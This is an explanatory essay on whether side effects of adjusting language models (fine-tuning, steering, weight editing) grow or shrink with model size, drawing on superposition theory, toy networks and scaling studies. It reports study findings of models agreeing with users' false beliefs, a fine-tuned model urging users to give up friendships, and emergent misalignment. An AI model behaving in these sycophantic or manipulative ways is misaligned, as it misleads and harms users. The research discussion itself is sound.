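# Does behavioral entanglement inside language models grow or shrink with scale?

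## What behavioral entanglement is and why model size might matter

Behavioral entanglement is the tendency of a change aimed at one behavior of a language model to change other behaviors too. A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and a behavior is any regular pattern in that text, such as refusing dangerous requests, keeping answers short or getting sums right. Developers adjust behaviors after the main training, and although they generally want to change only the behavior they chose, the adjustment often affects others.

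Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, measured one such case. They rewrote chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer tone, trying to keep the content the same, and trained five models on the result. They then asked the models questions with checkable answers about medicine, general facts and conspiracy theories. The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.43 percentage points on average and by 11 points when the user had stated a false belief. In one example, a user writes that they are feeling down and think the Earth is flat. The original model replies that the Earth is a sphere, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees that it is flat. To check whether any retraining would increase errors, the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations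 rewritten in a cold, blunt style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so warmth is a more likely cause of the errors than retraining itself.

Warmth reduced accuracy in all five models, from one with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the usual measure of its size) up to OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. On MMLU, a standard exam-style test of general knowledge, only the 8-billion-parameter model got clearly worse, losing 8.6 points. Five models from four developers are too few to tell whether side effects typically persist at every size or appear only in the smallest models.

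Does behavioral entanglement grow or shrink as language models get larger? The answer matters to anyone who tries out a method of control on a small, cheap model and hopes to use it on a large one. If entanglement shrinks with scale, tests on small models exaggerate the side effects; if it grows, they miss some. (Some authors use the same phrase for correlated answers across different models, as Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) do in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, which is another matter.)

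### How a model holds a behavior, and how people change it

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. For each word or piece of a word, the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back, so a vector *x* leaves the layer as *x* + *F*(*x*), where *F* is the layer's computation. This running vector is called the residual stream, and its length, *m*, is the model's width. The numbers the model computes as it runs are its activations, which change with the input. The parameters, or weights, determine what each layer computes and stay fixed after training.

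A feature is a property of the input or of the model's state that the model represents internally, such as a text being in French or a request looking harmful. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in activation space. The further the activation vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. On this view, a behavior can also have a direction, and pushing the activations along it should produce more of the behavior.

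There are three main ways to change a model after its original training. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples, like the warm replies above, and adjusts the weights wherever that helps. Weight editing changes a few chosen weights by a calculated amount, typically to replace a single fact. Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the activations while the model runs. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, obtain a steering vector by comparing a model's average activations on prompts that express a behavior with those on prompts that suppress it. They then replace the activation *h* at one layer with *h* + *αnv*, where *v* is the steering direction, *α* is the steering strength and *n* is a factor that puts different layers on a common scale.

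Steering experiments give a rough idea of how common off-target effects are, meaning changes in behaviors the intervention was not meant to affect. Ong and colleagues steered about fifty behaviors, one at a time, in three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and scored 67 behaviors each time. Between 33 and 50 percent of the tested pairs of steered and scored behaviors showed a statistically reliable link, which is about 22 to 33 side effects per steered behavior.

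### Crowding and shared representation

Two different causes could link behaviors in a language model, so that changing one also changes the other. The model may be too small to represent two unrelated behaviors separately, in which case a larger model could keep them apart. Alternatively, both behaviors may depend on the same mechanism, and the link would then remain at any model size.

Unrelated features can interfere with one another because of crowding. A space of *m* dimensions has room for only *m* directions at right angles to one another, and language models appear to represent far more features than that. They do this through superposition, which means letting the directions overlap slightly. Moving the activations along one direction then also moves them a little along others. More width should reduce this interference, because two randomly chosen directions get closer to a right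 angle as dimensions are added. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that their squared overlap averages 1/*m*.

In shared representation, one internal feature drives several behaviors. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, deliberately produced what looks like an example. They trained a model on documents about an invented character, Ducky, who explains science like a playful rubber duck and also discourages people from having human friends. The documents alone changed neither behavior. But when the researchers then fine-tuned the model only on rubber-duck explanations, it began urging users to give up their friendships. A model that had never seen the documents did not do this after the same fine-tuning. Across three invented characters and two models, the behavior left out of fine-tuning appeared in 23 to 93 percent of replies to questions designed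 to test for it.

Hahm and colleagues used steering to test whether this is crowding, with two directions that happen to lie close together. Steering the model toward the rubber-duck style brought out the hostility to friendship in up to 70 percent of replies. When they subtracted the part of the steering vector that pointed along the friendship direction, the rate still reached 60 percent, so overlap between the two directions can't account for the whole link. A natural reading is that the model had stored a character with both traits, and that evoking one trait evokes the character and therefore the other trait. The experiment doesn't prove that reading, because the subtraction removes only the overlap that the researchers' method of finding directions can detect. They leave the mechanism to later work.

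*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) provides a similar hint. It reports steering five supposedly separate traits of an AI agent along directions at right angles to one another, yet this mostly changed a single disposition, how much the model acted on its own initiative. In the larger survey by Ong and colleagues, the similarity of two steering directions explained at most 23 percent of the variation in how strongly one behavior affected another. That is poor support for overlap as the main explanation, but it doesn't rule out crowding, because a steered vector still passes through many later layers, where other features can interfere with it.

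Extra width may not reduce entanglement that comes from shared representations. If politeness and agreement both depend on one feature, a model with twice the width can keep using that feature for both. Such sharing is also a large part of why training generalizes, so eliminating it would be undesirable. A model that had to learn honesty separately for medicine, law and cooking would be of little use. But desirable and undesirable links may depend on the same mechanisms.

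### Two rival expectations

If entanglement comes mainly from crowding, larger models should be easier to adjust without side effects. They have more dimensions and weights, so unrelated behaviors can be further apart, and changing one should not affect the others. Only the smallest warm model lost general knowledge, as this view would predict.

The opposite could also be true, because larger models know more and can do more. They presumably represent more features, which may fill the extra width as fast as it is added. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) offers some support for both expectations. It studies a toy model, a very small network whose only task is to store features and recover them. When superposition is strong, the error falls in inverse proportion to width, so doubling the width roughly halves it. But strong superposition also lets the network represent many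 more features, which overlap with each other. As width grows, each overlap gets smaller while the number of overlapping features may rise, so we can't infer the net effect on a real model's behavior from either fact alone.

Larger models may also form more links of the shared kind. A larger model that represents people in more detail might have a single concept of "a careless person" or "an eager-to-please assistant" that affects many behaviors, while a smaller model has only a loose collection of habits. Training the larger model on one of those behaviors could then bring out the others. The best-known concern of this kind is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, leads to broadly harmful behavior.

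Both expectations can be right. Crowding could fall with size while shared representation rises, and a study would then find more or less entanglement depending on which of them its intervention disturbed. A single number for entanglement at a given size is therefore of limited use unless the experiment separates the two causes.

### What counts as a larger model

The argument about crowding concerns width, but people mostly describe models by their parameter counts, which can grow much faster than width. Meta's Llama 3 models are dense, meaning that every parameter takes part in processing every word. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the 405-billion-parameter model has about 50 times as many parameters as the 8-billion-parameter model but is only 4 times as wide. The rest of the growth comes from more layers and bigger computations inside each layer.

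Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which the gap is wider still. Parts of each layer consist of many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each word to a few of them. The active parameter count, the number of parameters the model uses for any one word, is therefore much smaller than the total. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls this design the main way for production systems to add capacity without a matching rise in the computation needed to run them. For example, the larger model in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has 128 experts per layer and the smaller has 32, but both use four at a time and have the same width.

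| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Layers | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.9 billion | 3.6 billion | 24 | 2,880 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 116.8 billion | 5.1 billion | 36 | 2,880 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | all | 32 | 4,096 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | all | 80 | 8,192 |
| Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | all | 126 | 16,384 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 43 | 4,096 |
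| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 61 | 7,168 |

The larger gpt-oss model has 5.6 times as many total parameters as the smaller one and 1.4 times as many active parameters, but both have the same width. If entanglement depends on crowding in the residual stream, the larger model should show little improvement, although its additional experts may provide some room inside the layers.

The largest model in the table, from the Chinese company DeepSeek (2026), has about four times the parameters of the largest Llama and less than half its width. DeepSeek's earlier V3 model already had 7,168 dimensions (*LIMINAL*, 2025), so the company more than doubled the parameter count without widening the layers' input. It did widen the stream between the layers, using a technique called hyper-connections that keeps four vectors there instead of one. Each layer still reads a single blended vector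 of the old length. It is unclear whether the width of the stream or the width of the layers' input is the one that matters for crowding. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) also points out that most methods for inspecting a model's internals assume a single stream and don't transfer directly.

### What muddies a comparison between sizes

Suppose a researcher chooses a measure of size, changes the same behavior in a small model and a large one, and counts the side effects in each. Several things besides size could still explain a difference between the counts.

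Differences in training are probably the most serious confounder when comparing models of different sizes. Such models often come from different developers, who use different training texts and different post-training, the later stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. *Value Entanglement* (2026) tested whether models confuse kinds of goodness, for instance by rating a sentence as morally worse because its grammar is bad. Most of the openly available models did, across sizes from 4 to 72 billion parameters. The degree of confusion tended to be similar within a model family, which suggests that a developer's training methods predict the confusion better than model size does. Anyone who compared a small model from one family with a large model from another could therefore easily mistake a difference in training for an effect of scale.

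A less obvious problem is that larger models usually start with fewer errors, so the comparison between sizes can depend on whether the increase is measured in percentage points or in proportion to the baseline. Suppose an intervention raises a small model's error rate from 30 to 36 percent and a large model's from 5 to 10 percent. The small model's increase is larger in percentage points (6 against 5), but the large model's is much larger in proportion, since its errors double while the small model's rise by a fifth. Ibrahim and colleagues found a similar pattern across tasks in the warmth experiment, where the largest proportional increases came on tasks where the original models had made the fewest mistakes. At the other extreme, if a model already can't do a task such as long division, an intervention can't make it worse at that task.

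It is also difficult to intervene equally strongly on two models. The same steering strength may barely affect one model and make another produce gibberish. Ong and colleagues found that the usable range of strengths varied so much between their models that they compared effect sizes only within each model. Fine-tuning has the same problem, since the same number of training steps may change the target behavior by different amounts in different models. If an intervention barely changes the target behavior in a large model, it will also have few side effects, and it would be wrong to count that as precise control.

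Last, studies often test too few model sizes. With only two, any chance difference in training will look like a trend with size. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of steering's side effects, checks its findings across three sizes of one model family, from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. That is better than most, but three sizes so close together can't establish a trend that would hold for models hundreds of times larger.

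A clean comparison would use a family of models with the same design, training texts and post-training, at five or more sizes spread over a wide range. It would vary width, depth and the number of experts separately, and train each size more than once to see how much results differ by chance. Researchers would tune each intervention until it changed the intended behavior by the same amount in every model, then measure other behaviors and report starting scores along with the changes. They would also repeat something like the subtraction test on Ducky at each size, to see whether the links that remain come from overlap. Public models only partly meet these conditions. DeepSeek trained its two V4 models on unusually similar amounts of text, 32 and 33 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), but there are only two models, and the larger one is wider and deeper and has more experts.

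## What the theory of superposition predicts as models widen

Crowding is the only one of the two causes of entanglement that has a mathematical theory. Researchers can build a tiny network with a known width and number of features, then observe what changes as the width grows. The remaining interference depends on how many features the wider network represents and how many are active at once.

### A network that only stores features

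Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, introduced the toy network from which most of this theory starts. Its input *x* is a list of *n* numbers, one for each feature, and most of them are zero on any given input. The network squeezes the list into *m* numbers, fewer than *n*, and then tries to restore the original. In the notation of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, which uses the same network, the two steps are:

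*h* = *W*ᵀ*x*, then output = ReLU(*Wh* + *b*)

Row *i* of the matrix *W* is the direction that stores feature *i*, so *h* is the sum of the directions of all active features, each multiplied by that feature's value. To read feature *i* back, the network takes the overlap (the dot product) of *h* with that direction, adds an offset from the list *b*, and applies ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to minimize the loss, which is the average squared difference between the output and the input.

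Storing an extra feature in superposition lets the network restore it, but the feature's direction interferes with others. Elhage and colleagues explain that without the ReLU, the benefit never outweighs the interference once the dimensions are full. A purely linear network with *m* dimensions therefore stores the *m* most important features at right angles and drops the rest.

A small example from *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* shows how the ReLU changes this. Two features have to share a single dimension, so the network stores the first as +1 and the second as −1. If only the first is active, *h* is positive, and the ReLU sets the second feature's negative readout to zero. The readout fails only when both are active, because they cancel. If each feature is active independently with probability *p*, the expected squared error is 2*p*². A network that stored one feature and always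 output zero for the other would have an error of *p*. At *p* = 0.01, sharing the dimension gives an error of 0.0002 instead of 0.01, which is fifty times smaller. Sharing gives the lower error whenever *p* is below one half, and by a larger factor the rarer the features are.

With more features and more dimensions, some overlaps are positive, and the ReLU alone can't remove them. A negative offset in *b* then works as a threshold that cancels small positive readings but also makes the true ones slightly too low. Language seems well suited to superposition because so many of its features are rare. Elhage and colleagues use themselves as an example. Language models have learned about several of them, although their names presumably make up far less than one in a million tokens of text.

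### Why overlap falls as one over the width

Two random directions of length 1 in *m* dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√*m*, which is 0.032 at a width of 1,000 and 0.008 at a width of 16,000. If we rotate the space until the first direction lies along the first axis, their overlap is the first coordinate of the second direction. The squares of that direction's *m* coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each square averages 1/*m*, and a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√*m*.

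Training might be expected to find a much better arrangement than a random one, but when features far outnumber dimensions there isn't one. The proof is short. Write the overlaps between all *n* directions into an *n*-by-*n* table. Each direction's overlap with itself is 1, so the diagonal adds up to *n*, and so do the table's eigenvalues. Only *m* of the eigenvalues can differ from zero, because the directions lie in *m* dimensions. The sum of their squares is smallest when all *m* are equal, which gives *m* × (*n*/*m*)² = *n*²/*m*. That sum also equals the sum of all the squared entries in the table. Taking away the *n* ones on the diagonal leaves at least *n*(*n* − *m*)/*m* for the overlaps between different features, spread over *n*(*n* − 1) entries. So

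mean squared overlap ≥ (*n* − *m*) / (*m*(*n* − 1))

and the largest overlap must be at least the square root of this, a limit that mathematicians call the Welch bound. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions the minimum is 0.0009, against 0.001 for random directions. Perfect packing would reduce the squared overlap by only a tenth.

### Weak and strong superposition

How overlap affects performance depends on how many features the network stores. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* controls that number through weight decay, a training setting that normally pulls weights toward zero. With ordinary weight decay, the toy network shows weak superposition, in which it gives roughly *m* features a direction each and ignores the rest. Reversing the sign, so that training pushes the weights away from zero, produces strong superposition, in which every feature has a direction and the directions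 overlap.

More width reduces the loss in both cases, but for different reasons. Under weak superposition, the loss comes from the features the network ignores, and extra width lets it represent the next most common ones. How fast the loss falls depends on how quickly features become rare. If the frequency of the *i*-th most common feature is proportional to 1/*i*^α, with α above 1, the loss falls roughly as 1/*m*^(α−1). The loss follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do.

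Under strong superposition, the errors come from overlap between features, so the loss falls as 1/*m* almost regardless of how often each feature appears. The researchers tested networks with widths from 8 to 1,024 on 10,240 features, using three very different patterns of feature frequency. The fitted exponents were 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89, where an exact 1/*m* law would give 1. The rule breaks down when a few features are much more common than the others. The common features then take up more room in the network, and the loss falls faster than 1/*m*.

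Width by itself can also change how many features the network stores. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the toy network on features that were all equally common and found that narrow versions still left some out entirely. If *E* features are active at once on average, the network stores all *n* features only when its width exceeds a critical value that grows as *E* log(*n*/*E*). For 10,000 features with 50 active, *E* log(*n*/*E*) is about 265, although the threshold also depends on a constant factor. A small network can therefore show no interference with a feature because it doesn't store that feature, which matters when comparing models of different sizes.

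### The test on real language models

The same study then looked for the 1/*m* law in four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. It treated every token in a model's vocabulary as a feature. The last layer of a language model has one direction for each token, and the model scores each possible next token by the overlap between its direction and the final activation vector. No token had a direction of length zero, and the vocabulary is far larger than the width, so by this measure the models are in strong superposition. The mean squared overlap between token directions fell roughly as 1/*m*, though the data were too noisy for the researchers to fit a line.

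To fit the loss, the researchers measured how well each model predicted text from four collections. They modeled the loss as a term proportional to 1/*m*^*a*, where *m* is the model's width, plus a constant for each combination of model family and collection. The constant represents loss that greater width can't remove, such as loss from the inherent unpredictability of language. The best fit was *a* = 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the toy model's prediction of 1.

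But the result for tokens may not hold for behaviors. A developer fixes the vocabulary before training, so the number of tokens *n* stays the same within a model family while the width *m* grows, which is the most favorable case for a larger model. Nobody fixes the number of features for behaviors such as flattery, caution or legal reasoning, and a larger model may well have more of them. Those features also act mostly in the middle layers, whereas the test measured overlap at the output. And low overlap between the directions for "cat" and "treaty" doesn't show whether changing a model's tone will affect its accuracy.

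The fit to the loss is also weaker evidence than it looks, because wider models in these families are also deeper and have more parameters, so their loss would fall with width even if overlap had no effect. The study itself includes a part of the loss that depends on depth, and suggests that this part and the width-dependent part shrink together in well-proportioned models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* similarly cautions that the measurements support one interpretation of the output layer but don't identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. A better test would change the width or the feature frequencies directly and check whether interference predicts the resulting change in loss.

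Even if the law holds for behaviors, a larger model reduces overlap only modestly, because width grows much more slowly than the parameter count. In DeepMind's Chinchilla models, a hundred times the parameters means only about six times the width, which reduces a typical overlap by a factor of 2.5.

### One push and many small spills

Steering a model by one unit along one feature's direction changes the reading of any other feature by the overlap of the two directions. This change, called a spill here, is typically 1/√*m*. There are about *n* other features, so the squared spills add up to about *n*/*m*. The Welch argument shows that even the best arrangement of directions can only reduce this sum to *n*/*m* − 1, averaged over the choice of steered feature.

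The size of each spill depends only on the width, but the total also depends on how many features the wider model has. The feature counts below are invented, since nobody knows the true ones. The largest Llama 3 model has a width of about 16,000.

| Width *m* | Features *n* | Typical spill | Sum of squared spills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.032 | 10 |
| 16,000 | 10,000 | 0.008 | 0.6 |
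| 16,000 | 160,000 | 0.008 | 10 |
| 16,000 | 1,600,000 | 0.008 | 100 |

Each spill is four times smaller in the wide model whatever else happens. The total falls if the number of features stays fixed, stays level if features grow in proportion to width, and rises if they grow faster. (In the second row the features would even fit at right angles, and a well-arranged model could get the total down to zero.)

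In the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, doubling the width doubled the number of features learned, as long as there were plenty left to learn and all were equally rare. The total would then stay constant. For the number of features to grow faster than the width, the additional features must be rarer. Elhage and colleagues borrow a limit from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse data from few measurements. It allows roughly 1/(*p* ln(1/*p*)) features per dimension, up to a constant, where *p* is the probability that a feature is active. That is about 22 features per dimension if each is active one time in a hundred, and 145 if each is active one time in a thousand. Larger models seem to learn rarer facts, so growth faster than the width is plausible.

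There is probably also a limit on how many features a network of a given width can compute. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a result by Micah Adler and Nir Shavit about networks that must compute new features from stored ones, rather than just hold them. For certain families of logical tasks, a network of width *m* that can handle every task in the family, with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision, can compute at most about *m*²/log *m* features. A sixteenfold increase in width raises that limit about 180-fold. If the result applies to language models at all, the 160-fold increase in the last row of the table is close to the most it would allow.

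### What thresholds filter out

The sum of squares includes every spill, however small, but a model's later layers may ignore most of them. Suppose each feature's readout discards anything below 0.1. Overlaps between random directions are roughly normally distributed. In the narrow model of the first row, a spill of 0.1 is about three standard deviations out, so around 8 of the 10,000 features receive one that large. In the wide model with 1.6 million features, it is more than twelve standard deviations out, so no feature receives one, even though the sum of squared spills is ten times larger.

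This protection weakens when more features are active at once, because each one adds interference. If *E* features are active at strength 1, an inactive feature receives interference of about √(*E*/*m*). With sixteen active features in the wide model, the interference is back to 0.032, and about 1,250 of the 1.6 million inactive features now cross the threshold. Steering along one feature at four times the strength has the same effect. If a larger model has more features active on each word, or if changing its behavior takes stronger steering, it could lose much of the protection it gained from width.

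Guo and colleagues found the same dependence in trained toy networks. Once a network is wide enough to store every feature, its total error scales roughly as *E*² log(*n*/*E*)/*m*. The total number of features, *n*, enters only through a logarithm, so adding many rare features adds little error. Doubling *E*, the number of features active together, nearly quadruples the error.

Some combinations of active features can't be recovered at any threshold. Three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart, and the ReLU then perfectly recovers any one of them that is active alone. But if all three are active with equal strength, their directions cancel, and the result is the same as for an input with no active features.

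The extra width a model needs as more features become active also depends on how it reads them. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a single linear map that correctly reads every combination of *k* active features needs a width that grows almost as *k*². A method that searches for the few active features behind each vector needs a width proportional to only *k*, apart from a logarithmic factor. Transformer layers combine linear maps with nonlinear steps, so neither result describes them exactly.

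Another reason not to rely on thresholds is that spills can add up when something pushes on many features in a coordinated way. Elhage and colleagues attacked their toy networks with small input changes designed to do as much damage as possible. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable, and the vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension, the same *n*/*m* as in the spill calculation. A steering vector isn't designed to do damage, so its spills should mostly not line up. But the toy calculation assumes that the vector is a single clean feature, which it seldom is.

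The second is that the size of a weight is a poor guide to whether the connection is accidental. When features overlap in two successive layers, the weights between the layers also link unrelated features. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes a network with 128 features in 16 dimensions where these accidental links were often as large as the useful ones, so dropping the small links would not have separated the two. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, call the note very preliminary, and they could not preserve the full pattern when they trained the networks to the end.

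### Does a wider model have more room per feature?

In practice, the number of parameters is limited, so making a model wider means giving it fewer layers. The spill calculation leaves this tradeoff out. In *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition*, Katta (2024) uses the tradeoff to argue that the standard account of superposition is incomplete.

Katta starts from an early finding that a transformer's loss depends mostly on its parameter count and only weakly on its shape. If one model is twice as wide as another with the same parameter count, it has only a quarter as many layers, because parameter count grows with the number of layers times the square of the width. If both are trained on the same text and reach the same loss, Katta reasons, they have presumably learned the same features. The wider model must then fit four times as many features into each layer with only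 twice the dimensions, so it has twice as many features per dimension. By the spill calculation, each spill would be smaller by a factor of 1.4, but the total would double.

Katta finds this contradictory because the number of features that fit into a dimension depends on how rare they are, and their rarity comes from the text, which is the same for both models. Either the two models haven't learned the same features, or superposition within single layers doesn't fully explain how models store them. Katta doesn't settle which, but suggests that features may spread across several layers, or that models may use some denser form of compression in which capacity grows with the square of the width.

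This argument relies on assumptions it does not prove. The limit on features per dimension is a maximum, and the narrower model may be well below it, in which case the wider one can pack features more tightly without exceeding the limit. The argument also divides the features among the layers as though each occupied only one. The residual stream carries information from layer to layer, so many features probably occupy most of the layers, and the count per layer would then rise by much less than fourfold.

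Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) also cast some doubt on Katta's starting point in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*. They trained small language models in 152 shapes, at twelve parameter budgets from 0.3 to 50 million, and found that shape affects the loss. The best depth grew as about the 0.46th power of the parameter count. Under their approximation that parameters grow as depth times width squared, the best width would grow only as the 0.27th power, so a model with ten times the parameters should be less than twice as wide. These models were very small and shared one training recipe. But if anything similar holds for large models, well-designed models widen slowly as they grow, so crowding would also ease slowly.

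Mixture-of-experts models might avoid part of this tradeoff. Elhage and colleagues expected them to have less superposition, because neurons that matter only for German text can sit in an expert that the model doesn't run on French text. That would reduce superposition inside the experts, though not in the residual stream.

### Correlated features

All of these calculations treat features as unrelated, but the features behind a model's behaviors are often related. Warmth and agreement tend to occur in the same conversations, as do technical vocabulary and a formal tone. Random directions are the wrong starting assumption for such pairs, and training may keep their overlap large because the overlap is useful.

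Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks on features that always appeared together. With enough dimensions, the network stored these features at right angles. With fewer, it put them side by side, so that interference from one at least pushed the other's value in the right direction. With fewer still, it merged them into a single direction. This supports the hopeful view of scale, since a wider model could separate two traits that a narrow one has to merge.

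However, correlated features can overlap because the overlap helps the network, not only because it lacks room. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reviews experiments in which the network used correlated features to help reconstruct one another, since the presence of one is evidence for the other. The features' directions then formed clusters, either when dimensions were scarce or when the training used weight decay. A model with more features than dimensions, as every language model apparently has, could keep benefiting from such clusters at any width. The 1/*m* law would not reveal them. With 1.6 million features there are more than a trillion pairs, so the average overlap could follow the law even if the few thousand pairs that matter for a model's character stayed closely aligned.

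The theory does not cover shared representation, because the toy model takes its list of features as given and measures only how well the network reconstructs them. A network could reconstruct a shared feature without error, but changing that feature would still change every behavior that depends on it.

Features that never occur together raise a different problem, which may matter most for steering. In another of their toy networks, Olah and colleagues used two sets of 100 features, and no input contained features from both. The links between the two sets varied more than those within each set, and some were very large and negative. These links caused no errors on the training inputs, so training did not push them down. But steering often switches on a feature where it would not normally be active, such as playfulness in the middle of a tax question, and the model may never have learned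 to keep the interference small there. Extra width lowers the average overlap, but it doesn't create any training pressure to separate features that never occur together.

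## Do tasks overwrite one another less in larger models

Features can also interfere during training, when an update that improves one task undoes what the model learned from another. Experiments that train models of several sizes on the same tasks suggest that larger models retain rare tasks better during the original training. The evidence that size also protects older abilities during later fine-tuning is much weaker.

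### How common tasks crowd out rare ones

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) begins with a mixture of regression tasks simple enough to analyze exactly. In each task, a network receives a list of random numbers and predicts fixed combinations of them, which are the task's features. Each feature has a strength *λ*, how much of the correct answer depends on it, and each task has a frequency *π*, its share of the training examples. The features of different tasks lie at right angles, so learning one task doesn't help with another. The network compresses the input into *m* numbers that all the tasks share, and each task has its own output layer.

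Leaving out a feature adds *λ* to the error on its task, and so adds *πλ* to the average error over all examples. The best network of width *m* keeps the *m* features with the largest *πλ* (frequency times strength), so wider networks add features in decreasing order of this product.

Suppose one task supplies 95 percent of the examples and another supplies 5 percent, and both have features with strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and 1/25. Multiplied by the task's share of the examples, the common task's features are worth 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04, while the rare task's strongest feature is worth 0.05. A network of width four learns four features of the common task and none of the rare one. A network of width five also learns the rare task's strongest feature, because 0.05 is more than 0.04. More training would not help the narrower network, because it already has the best solution for its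 width. When the researchers trained real networks on 32 such tasks, training up to ten times longer brought no further improvement.

A rare task has another problem, which is the long wait between its examples. Each example produces a gradient, which gives the change to the weights that would reduce the error fastest. In this network, the gradient from the common tasks depends only on the part of those tasks that the network has not yet captured. Huang and colleagues prove that

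size of the common-task gradient ≤ 2√(*μδ*)

where *μ* is the largest *πλ* among the common tasks' features and *δ* is the sum of *πλ* over the features still missing. Once a wide network has room for nearly all of the common features, *δ* is close to zero and the common tasks almost stop changing the weights. Whatever the network learned from a rare example then survives until the next one. In a narrow network *δ* stays large, and the common tasks keep pulling the weights back.

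In the smallest possible case, two tasks share a single neuron, and each update from the common task multiplies what the neuron has learned about the rare task by about 1 − 2*η*, where *η* is the learning rate, the size of each training step. At a learning rate of 0.01, only 13 percent is left after a hundred common updates. The researchers saw the same pattern when they withheld a rare task for 1,280 steps at a time and then supplied all the missed examples at once. Narrow networks learned something from each burst and lost it before the next, while wide ones kept enough to build on.

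This competition continues at any width, between features that are barely represented and features that are narrowly left out. A wider network uses its extra dimensions to represent rarer features, so the competition moves to features that are rarer still. This supports the idea that larger models represent more features, and in the theory of superposition, the number of features determines whether total interference falls. But the network here is linear, so it gains nothing from superposition, and the experiment can't show whether the number of features grows faster than the width.

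### An invented task inside real language models

Huang and colleagues tested whether language models behave the same way by training five models of the open OLMo design, with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on ordinary text with an invented task mixed in. The four larger models all have 16 layers and range in width from 192 to 4,096, so this is one of the few experiments in which the models differ in size mostly because they differ in width.

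The researchers picked 100 random words and assigned each a hidden number from 0 to 99. Each example of the comparison task has two of these words and a third that indicates whether the first has the lower number, as in "address analyze pony", where "pony" means true. Ordinary text contains nothing like this, so the models could learn it only from the injected examples. A second task used the same kind of code for addition modulo 100. The researchers held out half of the 10,000 possible word pairs for testing, and varied how often examples appeared, from about a thousand in every training batch to one in every ten batches.

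Only the larger models learned the rarer versions. They got unseen pairs right, so they had learned the hidden order of the words and not just memorized examples. The models learned the task less well when the same total number of examples came in bursts up to 100 batches apart.

For the comparison task, the researchers also measured interference directly. They calculated the cosine similarity between the gradient from ordinary text and the direction that would most improve the task. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. It was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20-million-parameter model and about 0.00008 ± 0.02 in the 1-billion-parameter model, so ordinary text moved the larger model's weights almost at right angles to the direction that would most improve the task.

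The gap between 0.10 and 0.00008 overstates the difference between the models. The larger model's average is close to zero partly because positive and negative values cancel, and single batches still varied by about 0.02 either way. It is probably fairer to compare the spreads, 0.09 and 0.02, which differ by a factor of 4.5. Geometry alone could explain most of that difference. The larger model is about eleven times as wide, so if the researchers used the same number of neurons in both models, chance overlaps between random directions should be about 3.3 times smaller, by the same reasoning as the 1/*m* law.

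A positive similarity also means that training on ordinary text pushed the weights in a direction that helps the task, so the average of 0.10 doesn't measure damage. Two other results are better evidence of damage: the small model's similarity varied widely from batch to batch, and larger models kept more of their improvement between bursts.

The measurement covers one task in three models, and only the first-layer neurons with the largest gradients. Because the task is unrelated to the surrounding text, the measurement is a good test of crowding but a poor guide to behaviors that may share features, such as warmth and agreement.

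### Forgetting after fine-tuning

During the original training, old tasks keep coming back, so the model can recover some of what it loses while learning other tasks. Old tasks usually don't come back during fine-tuning. Researchers call the resulting loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting, which is a simple form of behavioral entanglement.

In *Effect of Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2022), Vinay Ramasesh, Aitor Lewkowycz and Ethan Dyer reported that larger models forget less, in what Huang and colleagues describe as a vision setting. Studies of language models have since disagreed, sometimes about what earlier studies found. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal cite a study by Yun Luo and colleagues as evidence that scale reduces forgetting, but *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists the same study as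 finding that forgetting gets worse with scale.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether larger models forget less by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on chemistry questions. Across many training settings, they measured how much earlier ability a model could keep at each level of chemistry skill. The larger models started with better general abilities, but the trade-off was the same at all three sizes, and high accuracy in chemistry always came with substantial forgetting. This comparison is stronger than most because it compares models that have learned the new task equally well.

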